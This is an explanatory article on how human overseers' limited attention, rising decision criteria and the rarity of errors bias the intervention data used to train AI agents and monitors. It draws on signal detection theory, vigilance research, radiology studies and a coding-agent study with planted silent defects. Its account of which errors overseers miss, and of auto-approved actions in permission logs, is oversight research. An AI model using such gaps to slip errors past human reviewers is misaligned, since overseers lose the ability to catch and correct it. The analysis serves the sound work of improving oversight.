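# How what human overseers notice biases the data from their interventions

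## What is intervention data, and how does an error get into it?

Intervention data records how an AI system, robot or vehicle (the agent) behaved while a person (the overseer) supervised it, and when the overseer stepped in. An intervention is any act by which the overseer stops, rejects, overrides or corrects the agent, such as grabbing a steering wheel or refusing to let a program delete a file. Developers collect this data to train agents that need less correcting, and to train monitors, which are automated systems that flag or block an agent's actions without waiting for a person.

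An intervention record marks the errors that somebody noticed and acted on, along with some behaviour that was fine. The agent's other errors are also in the record, unmarked among the actions that gave the overseer no reason to step in. Overseers notice some kinds of error more often than others, and the kinds they notice more often are not necessarily the harmful ones.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of programmers, shows the problem on a small scale. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The researchers had planted a silent defect in two of each person's tasks, where the agent's code broke a requirement of the task but passed the automatic checks that came with it. Sixteen participants caught one of their two defects and missed the other.

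Two of the tasks illustrate such a pair. In one, the agent's function for totaling members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Nine of the 12 people who faced this defect fixed it. In the other, the agent's code for building class attendance lists removed duplicate check-ins, but it also dropped anyone who attended more than one class. Three of 12 people fixed that defect.

Suppose one person catches the refund defect and misses the attendance defect. The record of the first task might contain a test with a charge and an equal refund, followed by a message asking the agent for a correction or a change typed in by hand. The record of the second contains a passing check and a handover, just as it would if the agent's code had been right. Asking people how sure they were would not have helped much, because participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43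 silent defects they failed to resolve.

### Forms of intervention

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists several forms of intervention, including taking manual control, overwriting an output and stopping the system. For learning from the record of interventions, the important difference between these forms is how much each reveals about the error that prompted it.

In a takeover, the overseer takes the controls and acts in the agent's place. The record then shows when the overseer intervened and what they did instead. This demonstration is not always good. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlling robots supervised simulated ones, and the researchers scored each correction against a fully trained policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation). The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

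An emergency stop records only when somebody thought things had gone wrong, not what was wrong or what the agent should have done. The mistake may have happened some time before the stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes emergency stops as the simplest form of human supervision to deploy, because the overseer supplies only a yes-or-no signal.

Software agents often have to ask permission before they act, and an overseer can intervene by rejecting a request. A rejection applies to one particular action and prevents the harm it would have caused, but the overseer can reject only the actions the software asks about. The last form of intervention is an edit, in which the overseer changes what the agent has already produced. Edits are the most informative form because they leave both the wrong version and the right one, although some edits reflect a change of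 mind or a matter of taste rather than an error.

The choice between these forms is informative too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a paper on how robots can infer what people want, points out that a person who switches a robot off has also decided against correcting it, which suggests that a correction would not have been enough. A log that records only whether someone intervened loses this information.

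### From error to record

For an error to appear in the data as an error, it must be in view, the overseer must notice it, judge it worth acting on and act in time, and the logging software must record the act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists most of these steps as conditions for effective oversight. For monitoring, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, the overseer must be able to act, which includes having the authority and the willingness, and a suitable intervention must be feasible at that moment.

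In the programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 silent-defect tasks that had a usable outcome. Participants resolved 28 and failed on 43. In 34 of the failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In six of these, the participant ran only the compulsory check. In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In the other five, the participant tested for a plausible problem that was not the one present. In five more failures, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not see what it meant. In the last four, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

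So roughly four in five failures happened before any result could have revealed the error. The faulty code was open in the editor throughout, and careful reading would have exposed it, which suggests that an error can be "in view" and still be easy to miss. The proportions would surely differ in other settings. These tasks were short and involved no moving vehicle or deadline measured in seconds, so whether people could act in time hardly mattered.

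The last step, logging, has little to do with the overseer's attention, but it can also introduce errors. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the telemetry documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, when the agent wants to use a tool, for example to run a command or change a file, the software logs "accept" or "reject" and the source of the decision. An "accept" whose source is "config" usually means that a rule or setting allowed the action and nobody saw a prompt, though the label also covers some prompts that failed. If a user working interactively chooses not to be asked again, later actions that match the saved rule also carry this label. A large share of the acceptances in such a log may therefore involve no human judgment at the time of the action.

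Rejections need similar care. If the user dismisses a prompt without answering, the software records a rejection. Before version 2.1.216, it also logged certain technical failures of the prompt as rejections. By default the event omits the details of the action, so an administrator who has not switched on detailed logging can see that someone refused a shell command but not which command it was. The software logs the decision when the user makes it, so a developer who approves an edit and repairs it by hand ten minutes later still counts as having accepted it. Much of this can be recovered from the source field, but not by a developer who simply treats "reject" as "error" and "accept" as "fine".

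### What silence can mean

Silence is a stretch of behaviour in which the overseer did not intervene, for whatever reason. It is convenient to treat silence as approval, which assumes that the overseer saw the behaviour and found it acceptable. That assumption is often correct, particularly when the agent is good at its job.

Silence can also mean inattention. In interviews that preceded the programming study, one participant described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another described giving the agent an instruction, doing something else, and coming back only to look at the result. But a lack of visible activity is a poor sign of inattention. Participants who resolved a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one, presumably because some of them were reading and thinking.

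A third possibility is that the overseer sees the flaw but tolerates it because correcting it is not worth the trouble. *MILE* (2025), a method for training robots from interventions, includes the effort of intervening in its model of the human supervisor. When that effort is high, the modeled supervisor steps in only if the robot's action would be far worse than their own. Someone with a hand on the joystick might therefore correct a flaw that they would tolerate if they had to walk across the room.

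Or the overseer may be waiting to see whether the robot recovers. In *MILE*'s model, people decide whether to intervene before they see the robot's next action, so they have to predict it, and they may predict a recovery. The eight supervisors in *Q-OIL* tended to take over when the robot had stalled, and it made less progress just before a takeover than at other times. They may have been giving the robot a chance to recover, or they may have noticed the trouble late. Either way, the data doesn't flag the moments before the takeover.

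Research on people who teach agents by reward and punishment gives another reason to be cautious about reading silence as approval. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 online training sessions by what the trainer did after correct and incorrect actions. In 125 of them, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and stayed silent after incorrect ones, so silence was a sign of disapproval. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. Only six sessions followed the pattern of punishing mistakes and staying silent after correct actions, and in the remaining three the trainer rarely responded at all. A stop button forces that rare pattern on its user because it offers no way to signal approval. The study shows that few people adopt the convention that silence means approval unless prompted, but it doesn't show that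 overseers disapprove when they are silent, because teaching a virtual agent is a different job from supervising a working one.

Telling people how their silence will be interpreted may not fix the problem. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 volunteers to judge the moves in videos of a Pac-Man game. The volunteers were silent 30% of the time on average. The researchers then told half of them that the agent would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and told the other half that silence would mean it could have done better. They trained an agent with each set of judgments and averaged its score over 1,000 games to measure how useful the judgments were.

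With no teacher, the agent averaged 426 on one board and 354 on another. With judgments made before any instruction about silence, it averaged 462 and 413. One group was then told that silence meant "no mistake", and with their judgments the agent averaged only 447 and 371, losing 15 of the 36 points gained on the first board and 42 of the 59 on the second. With judgments from a group that was told the opposite, it lost almost nothing (459 and 410). Both groups were watching mirrored versions of videos they had already judged, so repetition alone does not explain the gap between them. The instruction closest to ordinary oversight produced the least useful data, though with 13 people in each group this result is only suggestive.

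### Signal detection theory

Whether an overseer steps in depends on how well they can tell errors from acceptable behaviour and how much evidence of error they want before acting. Signal detection theory is the standard way to measure the two separately. It came from work on radar, and psychologists began using it in the 1950s to study perception. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who check the outputs of AI systems.

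The theory assumes that every action gives the overseer some impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Errors give stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary a lot, so a harmless action sometimes looks alarming and a real error sometimes looks fine. Plotting how often each strength of impression occurs gives two overlapping bell curves, one for acceptable actions and one, further to the right, for errors.

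The distance between the two peaks, in units of the curves' standard deviation, is the overseer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The curves coincide at d′ = 0, where the overseer can only guess, and barely overlap at d′ = 4. The overseer draws a line on the scale and intervenes whenever an impression falls to the right of it. The line's position, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is the criterion, c. A higher c means that the overseer demands more evidence and intervenes less.

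An error to the right of the line is a hit, and an error to the left of it is a miss. An acceptable action to the right of the line is a false alarm. If both curves are normal distributions with the same spread, two formulas give the rates:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The error curve peaks at d′/2 and the line is at c, so the share of the error curve to the right of the line is Φ(d′/2 − c). The curve for acceptable actions peaks at −d′/2, so the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c).

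As an example, take an agent that performs 10,000 actions, of which 200 are errors. The share of actions that are errors, here 2%, is the prevalence. The overseer has a sensitivity of d′ = 2, a figure chosen for illustration. Only the criterion changes from row to row:

| Criterion c | Hits | False alarms | Share of interventions that are hits | Errors left in silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 1,555 | 10% | 32 |
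| 1 | 100 | 223 | 31% | 100 |
| 1.5 | 62 | 61 | 50% | 138 |

A developer who looks only at the interventions will prefer the bottom row. At c = 0, nine interventions in ten are false alarms, so an auditor would call the data noisy. At c = 1.5, half of them are real errors. Raising c makes the interventions look cleaner because it removes false alarms, but it also removes hits. The number of missed errors rises from about 32 to 138, and they are hard to find because even at c = 1.5 they make up only 1.4% of the actions that drew no intervention. A reviewer who checked 100 of those actions at random would expect to find one or two errors.

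It is also hard to tell from the number of hits why an overseer missed errors. An overseer with d′ = 2 and c = 1 catches 100 of the 200 errors, and so does one with d′ = 1 and c = 0.5, but the first raises 223 false alarms and the second 1,555. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate alone cannot show whether sensitivity fell or the criterion rose during a vigilance decrement, the fall in detections of rare targets over a period of watching. The two are harder to separate in intervention data than in their laboratory experiments. Calculating d′ and c requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and the hit rate depends on the total number of errors, which a log of interventions does not contain.

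The model is a simplification. A robot moves continuously, not in separate actions, and the two curves may have different spreads. Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues note that this is fairly straightforward for inaccurate outputs, but for unfair ones it requires first choosing a standard of fairness.

### Missing not at random

So far the example has treated all errors as equally easy to notice. If they were, an overseer who caught half of the errors would catch about half of every kind, and the record would contain fewer errors than actually occurred but in about the same proportions.

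Suppose the 200 errors are of two kinds, 100 obvious and 100 subtle. The peak for obvious errors is three standard deviations above the peak for acceptable actions, and the peak for subtle errors is only one above it. The acceptable actions are unchanged, and the overseer's line stays where it was at c = 1, two standard deviations above the acceptable peak. The overseer catches 84 of the obvious errors and 16 of the subtle ones. The total is still 100 hits, with the same 223 false alarms, so counting interventions would not reveal the change. But someone who studied the hits would conclude that obvious errors were five times as common as subtle ones.

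A stricter overseer raises fewer false alarms but makes the distortion worse. At c = 0, the overseer catches 98 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, a ratio of about two to one. At c = 1.5, the overseer catches only 69 obvious errors and 7 subtle ones, or about ten to one.

Statisticians call data missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything on record. The textbook case is an income survey in which high earners tend to skip the question. In intervention data, the missing value is the label marking something as an error, and whether it is missing depends on the kind of error. An error's detection propensity is the probability that an error of that kind, at that moment, draws an intervention. If every error had the same detection propensity, a developer could correct for missed errors by scaling up the counts by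 a single factor.

In the formal model of Loftin and colleagues, a trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, then stays silent with probability μ+ if the action seemed correct and μ− if it seemed incorrect. Silence therefore follows a correct action with probability (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−, and an incorrect one with probability εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−. An overseer who can only object has μ+ = 1. If such an overseer misjudges one action in ten and lets three apparent errors in ten pass, silence follows 93% of correct actions and 37% of incorrect ones. Silence is then real evidence that an action was correct, but far from proof. The calculation also assumes that ε and μ− are the same for every error, which is false when some kinds of error are harder to see or easier to forgive.

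Detection rates can differ greatly between kinds of error. In the programming study, 75% of the participants who faced the refund defect resolved it, but only 8%, one person in 12, resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. If each defect occurred 100 times and people caught them at those rates, the record would hold 75 of the first and 8 of the second. Dividing both counts by the overall detection rate would give estimates of 181 and 19, although each defect occurred 100 times. Collecting ten times as much data would give the same wrong proportions with more confidence, and an agent or monitor trained on it would get hundreds of examples in which merging the classes appeared to be fine.

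Dividing the count of each kind of error by the fraction that people catch would correct the estimate. Dissanayake and colleagues could calculate these fractions because they had planted the defects themselves. A log from ordinary use does not contain these fractions, and if nobody ever catches a certain kind of error, its count is zero and division cannot correct it.

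## Do overseers miss more over time because they see less or because they act less readily?

People who watch for something rare tend to detect less of it as the watch goes on. Psychologists have studied this decline, called the vigilance decrement, since the 1940s. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research and shows that they still disagree about its nature. Watchers may get worse at telling targets from everything else, demand more evidence before they respond, or stop paying attention for a while. The cause matters to anyone who trains an agent on intervention data, because each one leaves different errors out of the data.

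### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more the longer they watched. This happened despite their extensive training and obvious motivation, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, so the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved around a blank white face one step every second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Participants watched for up to two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or one movement in every hundred. Detections fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the session.

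The size of the fall in detections varies between experiments. Klein and Feltmate redraw curves from three laboratories. Detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. The timing is more consistent. In *Vigilance*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories, See (2014) says the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the session, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that the loss for stationary signals was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Losses were larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes.

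Tired eyes can't explain all of the decline, though. In one of Mackworth's conditions, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detections then rose sharply. A phone call doesn't improve eyesight, so at least some of the decline must have come from reduced attention or willingness to respond.

The familiar curve, steep at first and then flatter, is also an average over many people. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that such curves rarely fit individuals well. A developer who discounted all overseers' silence after the 20th minute by the same amount would therefore be wrong about most of them.

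### Less sensitive or more cautious?

In signal detection terms, hits can fall because sensitivity (d′) falls or because the criterion (c) rises. We should be able to distinguish the two cases by the false alarms, because these fall along with hits when the criterion rises but hold steady or rise when sensitivity falls.

In 1963 two research teams applied this reasoning and reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that their participants' criterion rose, although hits did not fall in their experiment. Jane Mackworth and Taylor asked people to spot a brief pause in a moving clock hand and found that d′ fell. Two years later Broadbent and Gregory tried again with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. After every flash, participants answered "yes" or "no" and marked whether they were sure. Again d′ did not fall.

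In 1979, Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. Participants listened for targets in three blocks of 15 minutes. Some heard bursts of noise and had to notice when one contained a tone, so each burst held all the information they needed. Others heard a series of tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, and Parasuraman kept the share of targets the same at both speeds. Participants rated their confidence after every sound.

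Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, which suggests that people's criterion for reporting a signal rose. Sensitivity fell only when people had to compare sounds that came quickly with a remembered standard. This explained the earlier conflict. Overseers generally become more cautious about responding, and they also become less sensitive when events come quickly and the task loads their memory.

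In 1995 See and colleagues found evidence against Parasuraman's rule. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and measured how far sensitivity fell between the start and end of each session. Sensitivity fell in most conditions, and the average fall was 0.71 in units of the studies' own statistical variability. Under the rule, it should not have fallen in slow tasks where people had to spot a physical change without relying on memory, but the average fall in those tasks was 0.91, though from only seven conditions. They concluded that the loss of sensitivity was real and much more widespread than researchers had thought.

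### The trouble with near-zero false alarms

That conclusion depends on whether the studies could measure sensitivity in the first place. Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Rearranging the two formulas for the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F gives:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Calculating both quantities requires a good estimate of F. Participants in vigilance experiments often make few false alarms or none, and z(F) changes very quickly when F is near zero, so one false alarm more or less can change the answer.

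An overseer who starts a session with d′ = 4 and c = 1, and sees 500 acceptable events in each half, initially catches 84% of targets and can expect 0.7 false alarms in the first half. Suppose the hit rate drops to 50% in the second half. If this happened because the criterion rose to 2, the expected number of false alarms would fall to about 0.02. If it happened because d′ fell to 3 while the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the expected number would still be 0.7. But about half of the people whose d′ fell would raise no false alarms in the second half, and nobody could tell them from people who had become more cautious.

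The formulas can also give a wrong answer without warning. An analyst who observes no false alarms in either half has to enter some small false-alarm rate, because z(0) is minus infinity. If the analyst enters 0.1% for both halves, the calculated d′ falls from 4.1 to 3.1, even if only the criterion moved.

Other measures of sensitivity are not necessarily safer. Some researchers use A′, which does not assume bell curves. In their own experiment, Klein and Feltmate found that A′ fell from about 0.905 to 0.886 over a session. They also describe simulations in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity had not changed. In these simulations, another measure, Az, was more reliable when false alarms were rare.

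Thomson and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid this problem. Participants read a series of words and responded to names of four-legged creatures. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the other group, some of them were lures, names of creatures without four legs, and lures were as common as targets. When the researchers counted responses to all the words, sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups. The lures caused more false alarms, and when the researchers compared only targets with lures, the criterion still rose but sensitivity did not fall.

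This shows that an apparent loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but not that it always is. Fraulini and colleagues published a rebuttal, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues passed over large parts of the literature. Parasuraman's result, for example, is less open to the objection because he used confidence ratings. These give some information about how suspicious a sound seemed even when the listener would not have reported it, so his measure of sensitivity did not depend on a handful of false alarms.

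Skinner and Giesbrecht propose a different approach, using the Continuous Temporal Expectancy Task. People watch a stream of images, 90% of which stay on the screen for 800 milliseconds and 10% for 1,120, and respond only to the longer ones (the targets). In earlier experiments with this task, performance declined within three minutes. A participant would see roughly 216 images and 22 targets in that time.

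The task produces the decrement quickly, but people make few false alarms in it too, so on its own it does not solve the measurement problem. Researchers could loosen participants' criterion through instructions, rewards or more frequent targets, then produce the decrement several times in one sitting and collect enough false alarms to separate d′ from c. Skinner and Giesbrecht propose this but report no new data, so the proposal is not yet evidence for either side.

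### Lapses of attention

The argument so far has assumed that people are watching the whole time. Jerison and Pickett questioned this in 1963, when they suggested studying people's decisions about whether to attend to the display. Someone who looks away or daydreams makes no hits and no false alarms until their attention returns, and this kind of lapse involves neither a higher criterion nor poorer discrimination.

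Lapses in attention are easy to mistake for lower sensitivity combined with greater caution. Suppose an overseer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 pays attention only 59% of the time and never intervenes during lapses. Hits fall from 84% to 50%, and false alarms fall from 16% to 9%. An analyst would calculate d′ = 1.3 and c = 0.7 from those rates, even though the overseer's sensitivity and caution had not changed while they were paying attention.

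One way to separate the three causes is to vary the strength of the targets and plot the share that people detect at each strength, which gives a rising curve. A higher criterion shifts the curve towards stronger targets, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its maximum, because a person who isn't attending misses even the most obvious target.

McCarley and Yamani compared such curves from early and late in a task and found evidence of all three changes. Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to data from a much larger study and found evidence of lapses but not of a loss of sensitivity. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, the follow-up studies have found only the criterion and lapses to be robust contributors.

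Overseers probably miss more over time mainly because they act less readily and because they are sometimes not looking. Acting less readily, a rise in the criterion, is the best supported of the three changes, since it appears in both the oldest and the newest experiments. Lapses in looking also have good support, from a smaller number of recent analyses. A loss of sensitivity is the least certain, but Klein and Feltmate think it would be a mistake to rule it out everywhere, and it is still most likely to be found in fast tasks that load memory.

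### Why would any of this happen?

According to the resource-depletion account, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental supply faster than it can recover. The account predicts that performance will decline more steeply when the task is more demanding or the watcher is short of sleep, and experiments have found both. It most naturally implies that watchers get worse at telling signals from noise, though its supporters also use it to explain lapses.

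The underload account assumes the opposite, that watching is too dull to hold people's attention, so they get bored and their minds wander. It predicts that people will lapse more as time passes and do worse on easier tasks, but improve when the task becomes more varied or engaging. Some evidence supports this account. People report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and some experiments have found worse detection in an undemanding task than in a dual task.

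Both accounts could be right, one at low mental load and the other at high. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance declined under low and high load but not under moderate load, although later work has not always reproduced this. They also discuss a model in which people keep weighing the current task against other things they could be doing. If that model is right, a reward should restore performance. Adding rewards during a watch did help, but only briefly.

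Changing expectations would explain a rising criterion most directly. Participants usually practise with frequent targets, then meet far fewer in the real session. They respond too often at first, then less often as they learn how rare targets are. In one version of this idea, people adjust until they respond about as often as targets occur. Klein and Feltmate report that an analysis of 30 published studies supported this version.

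Raising the criterion would make an overseer miss many more errors. Suppose an overseer with d′ = 2 watches the agent that makes 200 errors in 10,000 actions. At c = 0, they intervene about 1,720 times and catch 168 errors. To intervene only 200 times, they would have to raise the criterion to 1.25. They would then catch only 80 errors, with 120 false alarms. An overseer who was neither tired nor bored would make the same shift after learning that the agent was usually right, and a rest break would not necessarily bring the criterion back down.

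No single theory covers all the findings, and Klein and Feltmate expect that several of these processes often operate together.

### What the cause does to the data

Suppose the same overseer starts at d′ = 2 and c = 0 and later catches only 100 of the 200 errors. If c has risen to 1, false alarms have fallen from 1,555 to 223, or from 16% of acceptable actions to 2.3%. If d′ has fallen to 1 instead, false alarms remain at 1,555. If the overseer has lapses, false alarms fall to about 924.

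The mixture of errors in the record changes too. Take the earlier split into 100 obvious errors (d′ = 3) and 100 subtle ones (d′ = 1), with the overseer's line starting one standard deviation above the peak for acceptable actions. Each of the changes below brings the total down to 100 hits:

| What changes | Obvious errors caught | Subtle errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of session) | 98 | 50 | 1,555 |
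| The criterion rises by 1 | 84 | 16 | 223 |
| Sensitivity to both kinds halves | 69 | 31 | 1,555 |
| The overseer lapses 32% of the time | 66 | 34 | 1,053 |

Of the three causes, a growing reluctance to act produces the lowest share of mistaken interventions but the most distorted sample of errors, with five obvious ones caught for every subtle one. Lapses in attention don't change that ratio if they happen at random, but they make a lack of intervention harder to interpret, because nobody was watching some of the behaviour. When overseers become less able to recognise errors, the ratio hardly changes, and the share of interventions that are mistakes rises only slightly, from 91% to 94%.

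This suggests a check that a developer could run without finding any missed errors. Someone reviews a sample of interventions from early and late in the session and calculates the share that were justified at each point. In the example that began with 168 hits, the share starts at 10%. It rises to 31% if the criterion went up, falls to 6% if sensitivity halved, and stays at 10% if the overseer lapsed. The check assumes that the agent makes errors at the same rate and of the same kinds throughout, which is often untrue when tasks get harder or the agent learns. It also needs a fair number of false alarms. If several causes occur together, their effects on the share may cancel out.

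### From clocks and flashes to an agent's work

Most of this evidence comes from people watching for one simple signal they knew in advance. An overseer of a coding agent reads varied material, often doesn't know what the error will look like, and can reread it. Hancock even argues that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, created by forcing people to keep a watch they would never choose to keep.

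That goes too far for some kinds of oversight. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies of automated driving in which drivers became worse at detecting critical events over time, and similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. In these jobs, as with Mackworth's clock, events arrive at a pace the watcher does not control, and a signal missed for a few seconds may be gone. A person supervising a moving robot is in a similar position.

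Reading is different because the material stays in view and the reader controls the pace. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline over a watch when the signal stays in view, and control over the pace also helps people in vigilance tasks. A faulty line of code stays on the screen until somebody reads it, so a ten-second lapse delays the reader but doesn't necessarily make them miss the error. Hemmerich and colleagues also mention a study of mammogram reading, where the image stays in view too, in which sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall with time. They suggest that the high stakes may have helped.

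More complicated displays do not reliably make the decline worse, either. The National Academies describe experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline. In another experiment, people watched three displays at once, and their performance began to decline from the first signal. The chapter does not fully explain the conflict, though practice may be part of it. In one study, detection stayed stable once several hundred trials had made it automatic.

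Even where there was little decline, participants who monitored many sources still missed plenty of signals. An overseer of an agent's work can likewise miss most of the subtle errors from the first minute, without any vigilance decrement. In the study of planted coding defects, participants failed to resolve most of the defects, although the tasks were short.

Permission requests are harder to classify. The agent waits for an answer to each one, which should protect against lapses. But many requests may come in quick succession, and the overseer has to compare each with instructions they read some time ago, as Parasuraman's listeners compared each tone with a remembered one. Unlike those listeners, who could do nothing when distracted, a distracted developer has to press something before the agent continues, and "accept" is the easiest choice. Direct tests of people checking agents, such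 as an experiment with 1,053 testers of a coding agent, are a better guide to this kind of work than the clock.

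## How do rarity, costs and trust change an overseer's readiness to act?

An overseer can become slower to intervene without being tired or bored. Someone who knows that an agent seldom makes mistakes has good reason to doubt their suspicions, and someone who gets complaints about every needless stop has good reason to ignore small problems. Both have raised their criterion for intervening. Signal detection theory has a formula for the optimal criterion, which gives a useful baseline, the share of errors that a fully alert, sensible overseer would let through.

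### The ideal criterion

Suppose an overseer has to decide about a single action. Silence is the wrong choice if the action is an error, and intervening is the wrong choice if it isn't. The overseer should therefore intervene when

P(error) × cost of a miss > P(acceptable) × cost of a false alarm

Both probabilities take into account how wrong the action looks, and each cost is the loss compared with making the right decision.

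How likely an error is depends partly on the prevalence, p. Before the overseer looks, the odds against an error are (1 − p)/p, or 49 to 1 if 2% of actions are errors. It also depends on the likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more often errors give an impression of that strength than acceptable actions do. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an error after looking are the odds beforehand multiplied by L. Putting this into the inequality gives:

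L > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The right-hand side, usually written β, is the likelihood ratio at which the overseer should start to intervene. The next step is to find the matching point on the scale of impressions, where zero is the midpoint between the two peaks. At a point x, the height of the error curve is proportional to exp(−(x − d′/2)²/2), and the height of the curve for acceptable actions to exp(−(x + d′/2)²/2). Dividing the first by the second and taking the logarithm leaves ln L = d′x. The ideal criterion is the point where L equals β:

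c = ln(β)/d′

Suppose again that the agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 actions and the overseer has d′ = 2. If a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, the costs offset the 49-to-1 odds against an error, so β = 1 and c = 0, and the overseer catches 84% of the errors. If a new version of the agent makes only 20 errors in 10,000 actions, the odds against an error rise to 499 to 1, β rises to 499/49, or about 10.2, and c rises to 2.32/2 = 1.16. The hit rate then falls to Φ(1 − 1.16), or about 44%, even if the overseer is not fatigued.

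This is a sensible response. If each false alarm counts as one unit of loss and each miss as 49, an overseer who stayed at c = 0 would accumulate about 1,740 units over 10,000 actions of the new version, nearly all from false alarms. Moving to c = 1.16 reduces the total to about 710. But these totals leave out the value of a correct label to whoever trains the next agent. An overseer who does the job well by this standard will leave more than half of the errors unmarked.

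The shift is larger for overseers who are worse at telling errors from acceptable behaviour, because it is divided by d′. With d′ = 1, the same improvement in the agent moves the ideal criterion from 0 to 2.32, and the hit rate falls from 69% to about 3%. An overseer who knows that errors are rare should almost never act on an impression that carries little information.

The criterion depends as much on the costs the overseer feels as on the odds. A needless interruption takes up the overseer's time immediately, while a missed error may hurt somebody else months later. If a miss is really 49 times as bad as a false alarm but feels only five times as bad, then at 2% prevalence β is 49/5 and the hit rate is again about 44%. An analyst can't tell from intervention data whether an overseer underweights misses in this way or weighs the costs correctly but believes that errors are ten times rarer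 than they are.

### The low-prevalence effect

People seem to become more cautious about reporting a target when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people who search images for a target miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. Psychologists now call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes miss rates that rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when researchers changed only the prevalence.

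The same paper pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares how people searched when about half the trials contained a target with how they searched when between 1% and 30% did. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence, a very large difference, while sensitivity hardly changed. The criterion shifted about as much for professionals as for novices. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Most of the low-prevalence conditions fell between 2% and 5%, so there is less evidence about errors as rare as a good agent's.

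The best test on working professionals comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer was still rare, rising from about 0.3% of cases to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six missed 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

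The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them more careful in the clinic. That is reasonable, but people may also concentrate harder when they know somebody is testing them.

The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the rates imply that c rose from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic. If each mistake had the same cost in both places, the ideal criterion would have risen by more than 2.5. The radiologists' criterion therefore moved in the ideal direction but not nearly as far, perhaps because a missed cancer matters much more in a real clinic. The calculated d′ also fell, from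 1.8 to 1.4, so caution may not fully explain the results. An actual overseer might well catch more than the 44% in the worked example.

Rewards don't easily undo the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a higher reward than common ones, but prevalence still influenced their searches more than reward did. Telling overseers that a rare error is very serious will probably help, but not enough to make them look for it as they would for a common one.

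People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that prevalence influences both whether people judge an item to be a target and when they give up looking. A developer who reviews a long list of code changes from a reliable agent may thus demand more evidence before flagging a line and also stop reading sooner, leaving any errors further down the list unexamined.

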